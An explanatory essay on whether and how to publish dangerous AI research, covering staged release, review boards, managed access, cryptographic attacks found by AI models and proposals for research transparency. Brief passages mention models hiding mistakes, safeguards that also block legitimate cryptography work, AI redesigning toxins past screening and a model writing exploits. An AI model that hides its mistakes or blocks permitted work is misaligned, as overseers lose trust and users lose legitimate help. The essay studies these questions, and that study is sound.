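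If a dangerous ability appears only at full size, watching the smaller versions gives false reassurance, and someone has to test the full model privately. Staged release also works only if each stage lasts as long as planned. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted computers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That left far too little time to study the model's social effects. Solaiman notes that staged releases have no standard length and that serious research on such effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

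### How a publication norm could work

OpenAI improvised. It chose what to withhold, assessed the results itself and decided when the experiment was over. For a norm that many organisations could follow, Whittlestone and Ovadya posed five questions:

1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should researchers use each one?
3. What process should govern the decision?
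4. Who should take part?
5. Who should manage and pay for all this?

Researchers probably differ on whether to review work before publication and release it in stages because they disagree about how the danger of misuse compares with the danger of concentrated power, whether restrictions work, and how soon much more harmful systems will arrive. Someone who thinks GPT-2 was harmless might still favour releasing it in stages, as practice for a dangerous model.

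The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, spent two years consulting researchers about publication. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations.

| For whom | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Researchers | State what the paper contributes and why, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it took |
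| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences early in a project |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify risks in their own or others' work |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors discuss consequences, as part of peer review |
| Conferences and journals | Use a separate process to decide what to do about risky papers |

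Together with the earlier proposals, these supply most of a working procedure.

A norm of review first needs a way to select papers, since nobody has time to review tens of thousands of them closely. The Partnership on AI suggests extra scrutiny for research that makes some activity vastly more scalable, enables the impersonation of people, affects vulnerable communities or departs radically from the usual designs. A short questionnaire could identify these cases and let everything else through quickly. The amount of computing used helps because it indicates what an attacker would need to repeat the work. The size of the scientific advance is a less reliable guide, since a minor improvement can make a harmful technique cheap enough for many people to use. Reviewers therefore have to ask about both the computing and the advance.

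Flagged papers then need suitable reviewers. An expert in neural networks can judge whether an experiment is sound but may know nothing about fraud or disease. The Partnership on AI therefore wants a mixed group of specialists to consider the risks separately from the paper's scientific merit. Its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* also suggests a shared pool of experts who sign confidentiality agreements, which would help small laboratories that cannot afford their own reviewers. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that Google already reviews its research for possible abuse before sharing it. However, companies seldom publish the details of such reviews, and an internal panel has a conflict of interest when the company would profit from secrecy.

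Reviewers must be careful not to penalize authors for disclosing risks. If they judge a paper's danger mainly by the risks its authors disclose, authors will learn to disclose fewer. The Partnership on AI warns against this and wants reviewers to reward thorough discussion of risks while assessing the danger themselves.

The best time for a first review is before the research begins. By the time a paper is ready, the researchers have spent months on it and need the publication, and reviewers can only choose among ways to release it. Before the work starts, reviewers can ask the team to use safer data or to develop a defence at the same time. Whittlestone and Ovadya compare early review to the boards that approve medical experiments on people, though they note that many AI methods are so general that nobody can predict their uses. A project that raises concerns at the start therefore needs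 a second review once it has results.

The reviewers then choose a form of release.

| Option | When it suits the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The marginal risk is small | Nobody can reverse it |
| Delayed release | Someone can use the time to build a defence | Another group may publish first |
| Partial release | Most of the danger lies in one component, such as the trained model | A skilled reader may rebuild what is missing |
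| Managed access | Other specialists need the dangerous component | Vetting is costly and can exclude honest people |
| No release | Every useful form of release is too dangerous | Nobody outside can check or build on the work |

A delay can end on a fixed date or when something happens, such as another group coming close to publishing the same result. Coordinated disclosure is the clearest reason for a delay, but it works less well for AI than for ordinary software. Microsoft can repair a hole in Windows, but the Partnership on AI points out that convincing fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, and it's unclear whom to tell about a new way to make it. The researchers could warn people who build detectors, but they would need a way to tell them from impostors.

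After the decision, the organisation should publish its reasons. Brundage and colleagues asked for this in 2018, and it is the main protection against commercial secrecy presented as caution. A useful notice would list what the team withheld, who the reviewers were, what kind of harm they feared, and whether the organisation sells anything that benefits from the restriction. Sometimes the reason is itself an information hazard, and the notice has to be vague. A company could use that as an excuse to hide commercial motives, so an outside reviewer should see the full reasons.

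A restriction needs an expiry date and a route of appeal. Reviewers have an incentive to say no, because people will blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice a useful paper that never appeared. An expiry date makes reviewers give fresh reasons each time they renew a restriction. Authors should be able to appeal to people other than the original reviewers, especially since a delay can lose them credit for a discovery. The Partnership on AI suggests protecting that credit with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the paper. Authors publish the code at once and the paper later. Anyone can then recompute the code from the paper and confirm that they had written exactly that text by the earlier date.

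The Partnership on AI acknowledged that its recommendations would take up the time of overworked reviewers and could become box-ticking that researchers resent. A completed review might also give people a false sense of security. Researchers already had some experience of such requirements, because the NeurIPS conference had begun asking authors for statements of broader impact in 2020.

A more basic weakness is that a voluntary norm binds only those who accept it, so a careful laboratory can lose its lead to a careless one, as Bostrom feared. Even an official adviser may lack authority. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity once recommended removing parts of some research papers, then withdrew that advice after seeing a revised manuscript. The Partnership on AI notes that this left it unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice.

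### Managed access to protein-design data

Microsoft and its partners have used most of this procedure for one dangerous finding. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's order contains the genetic code of something harmful. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a bioscientist on his team, began to investigate whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat these checks. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the tools could redesign toxic proteins in ways that the screening software missed. The researchers did this work on computers.

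The team kept the project confidential for about two years. It helped develop a fix, which went to DNA-synthesis companies around the world, and published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Conditions were good for coordinated disclosure because a known group of companies could repair the weakness.

After the fix, the team still had to decide what to do with the data and code. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some of those consulted wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and build on the work, while some urged restraint. The team published the paper and placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

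A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS, stating their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project. Microsoft and IBBIS divided the material into tiers by how hazardous it is, so someone who needs only a low-risk summary doesn't receive the most dangerous software. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The arrangement allows IBBIS to lift restrictions when the danger has passed, and it allows another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

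This arrangement is considerably better than asking readers to trust Microsoft, because a qualified sceptic can obtain the data and try to prove the company wrong, and Microsoft does not choose who gets access. Its weakness is that someone who has been approved can pass the files on, and only the agreement and the fear of consequences prevent this. A tool that stays on its owner's computers is easier to supervise. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives oversight of how people use the tools as one of its main reasons for managing access.

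NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interviewed more than 20 experts for this framework, which would apply tiered access to the AI tools themselves. For example, tools that predict how easily a virus spreads can help vaccine designers but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. The framework's two principles, matching access to the level of risk and balancing security against equitable access, will often conflict. A committee can easily vet a professor at a famous university, but an equally honest scientist at a small institute in a poor country may have no one the committee knows to vouch for them. Strict vetting would then exclude some of the people who most need tools for responding to an epidemic.

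One committee can manage the data from one paper, but running such a system for hundreds of papers a year would be much harder. Somebody also has to pay for it long after the authors have moved on to other work.

### A borderline paper

Suppose university researchers want to train a small AI model to examine a software update, work out which security flaw it repairs, and write a program that exploits the flaw on computers without the update. Hospitals and companies could use the model to find out which updates are most urgent, but thieves could use it to attack anyone slow to install them. The best commercial models can already do this work, but their developers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Most of the risk the small model would add comes from the fact that nobody could supervise its use on a home computer.

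The researchers fill in a one-page questionnaire when they propose the project. Their answers trigger a review because the work concerns computer security and would make a skilled job much cheaper. A project on compressing photographs would have been approved the same day.

The university asks three people to review the proposal: a security engineer, someone who manages updates for a group of hospitals, and a machine-learning researcher who does not compete with the team. They approve the project with two changes. The team will train and test the model only on flaws at least three years old, and will build a second tool that ranks updates by urgency without writing any attacks.

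Ten months later, the model can write a working attack for 31% of the test updates, at a cost of about $2 each. The best earlier model that anyone could download could do so for 6%. The same reviewers now have three weeks to decide whether the work should be published. They ask the researchers to imagine regretting publication a year later, then regretting silence, and to explain what went wrong in each case. In the first case, criminals attack hospitals within hours of every update. In the second, criminals develop the technique anyway and the hospitals have had no warning.

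Both stories are plausible, so the reviewers try to estimate how much time a delay would gain. They think another group will publish something similar in about a year. No single company can fix the weakness, which is that thousands of organisations install updates slowly. The team privately warns several large software makers and the national cybersecurity agency. They reply that they could speed up updates for the most exposed systems in six months.

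Full release would waste those six months. Withholding everything would leave hospitals without the warning or the ranking tool. The reviewers therefore decide separately about each part:

| Part of the work | Decision |
|---|---|
| The main finding, results and general idea | Publish now |
| The tool that ranks updates by urgency | Publish now, with code |
| The set of test updates | Withhold for six months |
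| The detailed training method | Withhold for six months |
| The trained model and the attacks it wrote | Managed access for six months, then another review |

The university publishes a notice with the paper. It names the reviewers, explains the fear of faster attacks, gives the one-year estimate and states that neither the university nor the authors sell security products. The authors also publish a hash of the complete version, so a rival cannot take credit for the withheld parts.

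The lead author appeals against one decision, arguing that outsiders cannot compare another model with the 31% without the test updates. Two new reviewers agree with her. The updates are old and already public, so a list of them would help an attacker very little. The university releases the list but keeps the attacks under managed access, and other security researchers can apply to check that the attacks work.

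In the fourth month, a company in another country publishes a similar training method, with code. The reviewers meet again early, as the notice requires in this case. They release the team's own method, since withholding it no longer protects anyone. They keep the trained model under managed access for the remaining two months, because the company did not release its own model and training one still takes money and skill. The software makers have finished about half of their work.

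The reviewers had expected a rival to take a year to appear, but one appeared in four months. If they had forecast this, they might have asked the software makers to protect the hospitals first. A skilled attacker might also have worked out the method sooner from the general idea in the paper, so the real delay may have been shorter than four months.

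## The case for withholding dangerous findings

The university in the last example withheld parts of a paper for a few months and always meant to release them. Some researchers would go further. They think a laboratory working in a dangerous area should keep its findings private unless somebody can give a good reason to publish, and that a few findings should stay private indefinitely. This reverses the position of supporters of open publication, who put the burden of proof on those who want secrecy.

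### Why a single paper might do so much harm

The case for withholding dangerous findings starts from the argument that nobody can take back a published result. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues advised AI laboratories to give weight to this when they do not know how dangerous a finding is.

Supporters of withholding dangerous findings think it does society little harm. They expect stricter publication policies to delay advanced AI only slightly, and they would welcome a delay because it would give safety researchers more time. They admit that outside researchers would lose the chance to find flaws in a laboratory's work, and that the laboratory would lose some of the attention that attracts investors and staff.

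A dangerous finding may need only one capable attacker to cause harm. Suppose 10,000 people can follow a paper well enough to use it, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of wanting to cause a disaster with it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), even though nearly all of them are harmless.

Suppose a paper is worth $1 million to honest users and a successful attack would cost $1 billion. Publishing is then a bad bet if it raises the chance of such an attack by more than one in 1,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the decision depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. The case for withholding is therefore much stronger for a new virus than for a text generator like GPT-2, which would mostly be misused for many small frauds.

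The $1 million is easy to underestimate, though. Withholding one paper may matter little, but a policy of withholding would apply to hundreds, and nobody knows in advance which ones another team will need. Withholding a finding can also leave people unprepared if a hostile team finds the same weakness, as supporters of openness argue.

Silence also works only if everyone who has the finding keeps quiet. Suppose ten laboratories make the same discovery and each has a 95% chance of keeping it private. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. The laboratory that publishes tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger, which Bostrom and two co-authors called the unilateralist's curse. Wasil and colleagues apply the idea to building advanced AI. Even if nine groups in ten are very careful, the least careful tenth may be the most likely to deploy a dangerous system, and open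 publication gives it access to the careful groups' ideas. This is a good reason for laboratories to agree on a common rule, but not for one of them to stay silent alone when nine others already have the finding.

Biologists have sometimes withheld a dangerous detail while keeping much of the benefit of their research. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new form of a very lethal nerve toxin in 2012. The scientists left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but gave it to colleagues who could work on an antitoxin. In 2011 a US advisory board asked researchers to remove from a bird-flu paper the details of how they had made the virus spread through the air between mammals. Leading flu researchers then paused such experiments for about a year while officials worked on safety rules. The secrecy was temporary, and *Science* eventually published the article.

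A 1946 US law made information about producing nuclear weapons secret from the moment it existed, without any official having to classify it. Governments could also control the materials and equipment, so someone who learned a secret still could not easily build a bomb. An AI finding that anyone can use on rented computers lacks this second barrier.

### Secrecy as a general policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that studies how to make highly capable AI safe, adopted a broad version of this position. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because doing so would help safety in some specific way.

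MIRI wanted a much clearer understanding of how intelligent systems work. Soares worried that this understanding might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it, and this concerned him more than the risk of a criminal turning a MIRI paper into a weapon. Keeping research private by default also let researchers pursue an idea without first asking whether it was safe to share.

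Because MIRI kept the research private, outsiders could not check it or build on it. In 2020 Soares reported that this line of work had largely failed. Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, since most ambitious research fails. But outsiders learned little about what MIRI had tried or why it did not work, so another group could spend years repeating the same mistakes.

OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding technical details from its 2023 GPT-4 report. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, but would become one because it would eventually be easy to do great harm with such models. His safety case for secrecy was therefore largely a forecast. The argument is still serious, because a company that keeps publishing its methods until they are dangerous will already have taught its rivals most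 of what they need.

Other companies were moving the same way. According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind suggested that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end. Wasil and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study as an example of a paper with large effects. It showed how to get a better language model from the same amount of computing, and they think it may have enabled more groups to build a powerful model.

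Their own proposals would give laboratories a regular way to make these decisions. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. A Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from the laboratory's safety and security teams, would review risky work. In a system called responsive access, the laboratory would store date-stamped findings in private repositories. The date stamp, like a published hash, would protect researchers' credit for a discovery.

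This resembles the review procedure described earlier, but the reviewers all work for the company whose research they are judging. Wasil and colleagues concede that laboratories could game each of their proposals, which depend partly on a genuine commitment to reducing catastrophic risk. They add that a group of laboratories, an outside body or a government could run the same system.

MIRI, OpenAI, and Wasil and his colleagues were mostly concerned with general knowledge about how to build AI. Any harm from such knowledge is indirect and hard to trace to a particular paper. A finding that someone could use against a particular system is a much clearer test of the case for withholding, and AI companies had several such findings in 2026.

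### The attacks that Anthropic published in July

Cryptography protects online banking, email and most other internet traffic. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The maker of a piece of security software can fix a programming mistake with an update, but if the mathematics has a weakness, every organisation that uses the method may have to replace it, which can take years.

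In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Finding the one on HAWK, a signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed, took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition for methods that would resist quantum computers. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

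The second attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), one of the most heavily studied ciphers. Standard AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the full cipher's safety margin is. Claude's attack on a seven-round version was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it was still far from practical and did not work on full AES.

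Anthropic notified HAWK's designers in June, about a month before publication, and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. When it published full papers on both attacks, it also notified the competition's public mailing list about HAWK. Conditions for coordinated disclosure were nearly ideal, because the designers were easy to find and no users were in danger while the designers considered the problem.

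Publication also helped with checking. Claude found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Once the papers were public, specialists could look for mistakes the researchers had missed. If a company withholds an attack, most of those specialists can't check it.

At the end of its announcement, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that mattered immediately in the real world. It thought academics, governments and companies would have to work out the answer together, and they had only a few months to do it.

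### The undisclosed weaknesses

In mid-November, about two weeks before the first public warning, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using the company's systems on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". This account comes from The Information, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. OpenAI has not published the internal message.

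On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points that many quantum-resistant cryptographic methods rely on. One contained a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that an attacker would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use today, and that the research had not improved the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice methods. The papers still worried many people, some of whom confused the results with a different set of discoveries made public two days later.

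On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to the agency, AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency named neither the companies nor the systems (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*). Officials reportedly saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

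Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

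The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened the security of their most capable models, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Their willingness to take on that expense suggests that they consider the weakness serious.

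In the same week, Anthropic published one set of cryptographic findings and confirmed that it was withholding another. The difference seems to be whether the attacks threatened anyone's security in the near future. HAWK was not in use, and the lattice attack requires a larger quantum computer than anyone has. The withheld weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now and cannot replace quickly.

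Withholding the method also hindered defenders less here than it usually would. The replacement standards already existed and use different mathematics, so an engineer can install them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. This weakens, in this case, the argument from supporters of openness that people cannot defend themselves against a technique they do not know about.

But the engineer wants to know which systems to move first. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and could not share all the details. In the post that Tsai quotes, he advised people to assume the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods that most websites use to set up secure connections. According to Faisal, two people told the Financial Times that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048, a very common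 form of RSA. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) recounts that on 7 December the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.

Neither company had named an algorithm, yet within five days of the first warning any attacker who read the newspapers had a good idea of where to look. This would be hard to avoid in any similar case, because thousands of organisations will not replace their encryption without a public warning, and a public warning encourages other people to search for the flaw. Meanwhile, engineers had to plan expensive work based on remarks from unnamed sources. Rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

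### The reported request to pause research

Withholding a finding is a smaller step than stopping the research that produced it. Several news organisations reported in early December that the NSA had also asked for research to stop. According to Faisal, the New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

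A Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) went further. Two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. They also said the NSA was considering further restrictions, including security clearances for some researchers.

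The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was helping the AI companies protect themselves from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

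| Question | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | News reports citing unnamed people | NSA, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the NSA ask for a pause? | No mention of one; they describe close consultation on disclosure | Yes | Did not say |
| Did the companies pause? | No mention of a pause; they restricted access to the findings | All three did, according to Reuters; Axios found it unclear whether all had | Did not say |
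| Is the government slowing research? | No direct answer; they warn that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries | Yes, in cryptography | No, it is protecting American companies and their technology |

The request probably happened. Three news organisations reported it, and the NSA could easily have denied it specifically but issued a much broader denial. The reporters may have relied on some of the same people, though, so their stories are weaker evidence than three independent witnesses would be. Who stopped what, and when, is less certain than the request itself.

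Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that it was up to the government to decide how such sensitive work happens and "who sees what when", according to Geo News. He accepted the government's authority over the subject but did not confirm that it had used this authority to stop the research.

### Goldwasser's objection

Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published her objection on 4 December, a day after the request was first reported. She opposes slowing down discovery, but accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosure. When a discovery threatens systems in use, she thinks it essential to handle it responsibly and allow time for repairs. She also welcomes closer coordination between companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers.

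Goldwasser argues partly from the history of modern cryptography, which people trust because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. They have no such reason to trust a method that nobody has attacked. She also doubts that a few laboratories or a single country can contain a mathematical discovery. If American companies stop looking, adversaries can continue, and they will have no reason to report what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument approvingly in their joint statement the next day. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, but her argument does not depend on her authority.

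The best evidence that others can find such weaknesses is that two companies did so separately, within a few months of each other. A third probably can too. One person quoted by Geo News said some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. Even if the companies had made their discoveries on the day of the joint statement, a rival 90 days behind could match them in early March 2027. The companies may not finish protecting their own systems until the end of June, and most organisations will take longer. A rival would also have to look in the right place and spend enough on computing, so the secret could last much longer, but nobody should plan on it lasting for years.

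The officials' fear of theft is the best reply to her. A company that keeps searching will produce more attacks that spies can steal. A pause makes sense if China is more likely to steal an attack than to discover it, and if American companies have already learned enough to warn everybody. It makes much less sense if China would soon discover the attack anyway, because defenders would lose their lead. Public evidence doesn't show whether theft or independent discovery is more likely. But the companies could reduce the danger of theft with better security, while they can't stop independent discovery.

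Others made stronger versions of the objection. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argued that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro wanted open research with responsible disclosure, which is close to Goldwasser's position.

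Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, was more concerned about the people who use the companies' models. On 8 December, as he was writing, Anthropic announced that customers could no longer use Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The company conceded that its safeguards might also block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. Grubbs pointed out that engineers most need help designing new cryptography when they are replacing a weakened system. He also feared that such restrictions would give the NSA the control over independent research that it had sought, on and off, for half a century.

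Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model, or six in every 100,000. Because hardly any sessions concern cryptography, this figure is a poor guide to how often a working cryptographer will meet a refusal. If one session in 10,000 were cryptographic research, for instance, 0.006% of all sessions would equal 60% of those research sessions.

### Checking a warning that names no algorithm

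Any cryptographer could read Anthropic's paper on its HAWK attack and run the demonstration code, but the December warnings gave outsiders very little to test.

| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | Only whether people who received a briefing agree |
| They are no immediate threat | Nothing, without knowing the algorithm and the cost of an attack |
| They do not affect the post-quantum standards | Not this claim itself, but anyone can look for other weaknesses in the standards, which are public |
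| The two companies found them separately | Nothing |
| The companies will replace their own encryption by mid-2027 | The methods that their public websites use, but not those inside the companies |

The best outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. His agency has the expertise to judge such a claim and did not make the discovery itself. But it learned of the discovery from the NSA, and he did not say what his staff had examined or whether they had reproduced the attack. Confirmation from a second government is better than the word of one, but it does not let anyone else verify the claim.

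The claim that there is no immediate threat deserves the most caution, because everyone who made it had an interest in preventing panic. It may well be true, since an attack can be a large advance in mathematics and still cost far more than any criminal could pay, as the AES result showed. But "no immediate threat" could mean that the threat is weeks away or years away, and a hospital deciding whether to replace its equipment this winter needs to know which. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. New encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied, so the threat to those messages depends on how long they need to stay secret.

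The refusal to give exact timelines makes the rest harder to judge. If the companies made their discoveries in June, rivals have had months to catch up and the government took a long time to warn the public. If they made them in November, the government acted quickly. There is a good reason to withhold the dates, since a rival who knew them could work out roughly how capable a model must be to find the weaknesses. But the dates would also show whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say.

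The companies could make some of these claims checkable later without revealing their findings now. Each could publish a hash of its full findings, as the Partnership on AI suggested for withheld papers, or deposit the findings in a date-stamped repository like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed. Once most organisations had replaced the weak methods, the companies could release the findings and prove that the text had not changed. Cryptographers could then judge how serious the weaknesses had been, whether both companies had found the same one, and whether the secrecy had been worthwhile. The joint statement includes no hash and gives no date for releasing anything.

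## The case for opening all research while guarding the models

Outsiders had to take most of the December cryptography warning on trust. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants that to be rare. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until about 2040. One of its main proposals is total research transparency, under which the companies building the most advanced AI would open nearly all their research to everyone but guard the models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, said in Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

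Plan A would go well beyond the usual practice of open publication, in which researchers choose which results to write up and when. Outsiders could follow experiments while they were still running and could also see failed experiments.

### How the research would become public

Plan A distinguishes two kinds of data centre. Some run finished models for customers, whose conversations stay private. Others train new models and run experiments. The companies would still own these research data centres, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure that each company recorded what it did there.

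The records would go into two databases. A closed one would hold the model weights, some of the training data and some technical settings, and no human, including the company's own researchers, could look inside it. An open one would hold everything else, including the code, the prompts and the reasoning that AI models write as they work. Anyone could request material from the open database, and a free public archive would keep a copy of all released material.

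Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres and run their own experiments on half-trained models. This would largely solve the problem of outsiders being unable to check results from models they cannot use. Someone who doubted a company's claim that its model lies in one run out of 1,000 could pay for 3,000 runs and count the lies, without having a copy of the model.

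To prevent anyone from smuggling out the weights, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auction that bandwidth. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan, says that copying a model out over the network would take decades. That would be true of a model of hundreds of terabytes, since about 630 terabytes could be sent in 20 years. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and would take under 12 days to copy. The speed limit alone would not protect such a model, though a thief would also have to outbid everyone else for the connection and disguise the weights in files that anyone could inspect.

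*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic, defends opening the code but not the weights. Someone who steals a finished model can cheaply train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but someone with only the code must pay to train a model from scratch. It also argues that code and training data are easier to audit than weights, which are still mostly unreadable.

Some readers disputed this in the comments, because several techniques for examining a model need only its weights. One author then conceded that most of the training data would sit in the closed database, where people could examine it only with the help of AI. This weakens one of the plan's main attractions, which is that total transparency is supposed to stop a company from secretly training a model to favour its owner or a political party. The public code would make such a scheme much harder to hide, but a bias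 from the closed data might still go unnoticed.

### Four ways to handle research under an agreement

Under all four proposals that the AI Futures Project considered, the United States and China could verify the agreement without trusting each other, the model weights would be safe from hostile governments, and the public could still use the best available models. The proposals differ in how much research continues and who can see it.

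| Proposal | Who can see the research | Can companies train new models? | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site; the public gets redacted reports | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send messages out | Yes | 14% |
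| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | None, because there are no new algorithms |

The percentages are rough guesses, and the team admits that it has no security experts. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of huge datasets, which would stay closed. The figure for filtered transparency is high because researchers can remember good ideas when they go home. On these guesses, total transparency leaks only 20 percentage points more than a policy that tries to keep the algorithms secret. Reducing the leak to 14% would mean confining the researchers and auditors, and outsiders could not then tell whether the auditors were doing their job.

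The project recommends total transparency because it thinks bad regulation is a greater danger than the help that openness gives to secret projects. Secrecy leads to bad regulation because it leaves the latest results known only to experts who work for the companies that the government is trying to regulate. Filtered transparency would add some academics and rival companies to the discussion, provided that officials chose the right ones. The project admits that companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them if they had no way to keep those results private.

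### What an investigator does not think to ask

In *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that outsiders need to see far more than the answers to their questions. She draws on the months she had just spent on the Frontier Risk Report, an outside assessment of several AI companies by her employer METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

METR had to justify each question in advance by showing an obvious connection to the risk that AI systems might pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its staff could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, because they already knew to worry about this. They could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Suppose a company had changed how it graded its models and accidentally taught them to hide mistakes. An investigator who had never thought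 of this would not ask about it, and truthful answers to every other question would not reveal it.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they showed it to more colleagues, they heard many considerations that had not occurred to them. Supporters of open publication similarly argue that errors in ordinary papers are more likely to be found when more people can read them.

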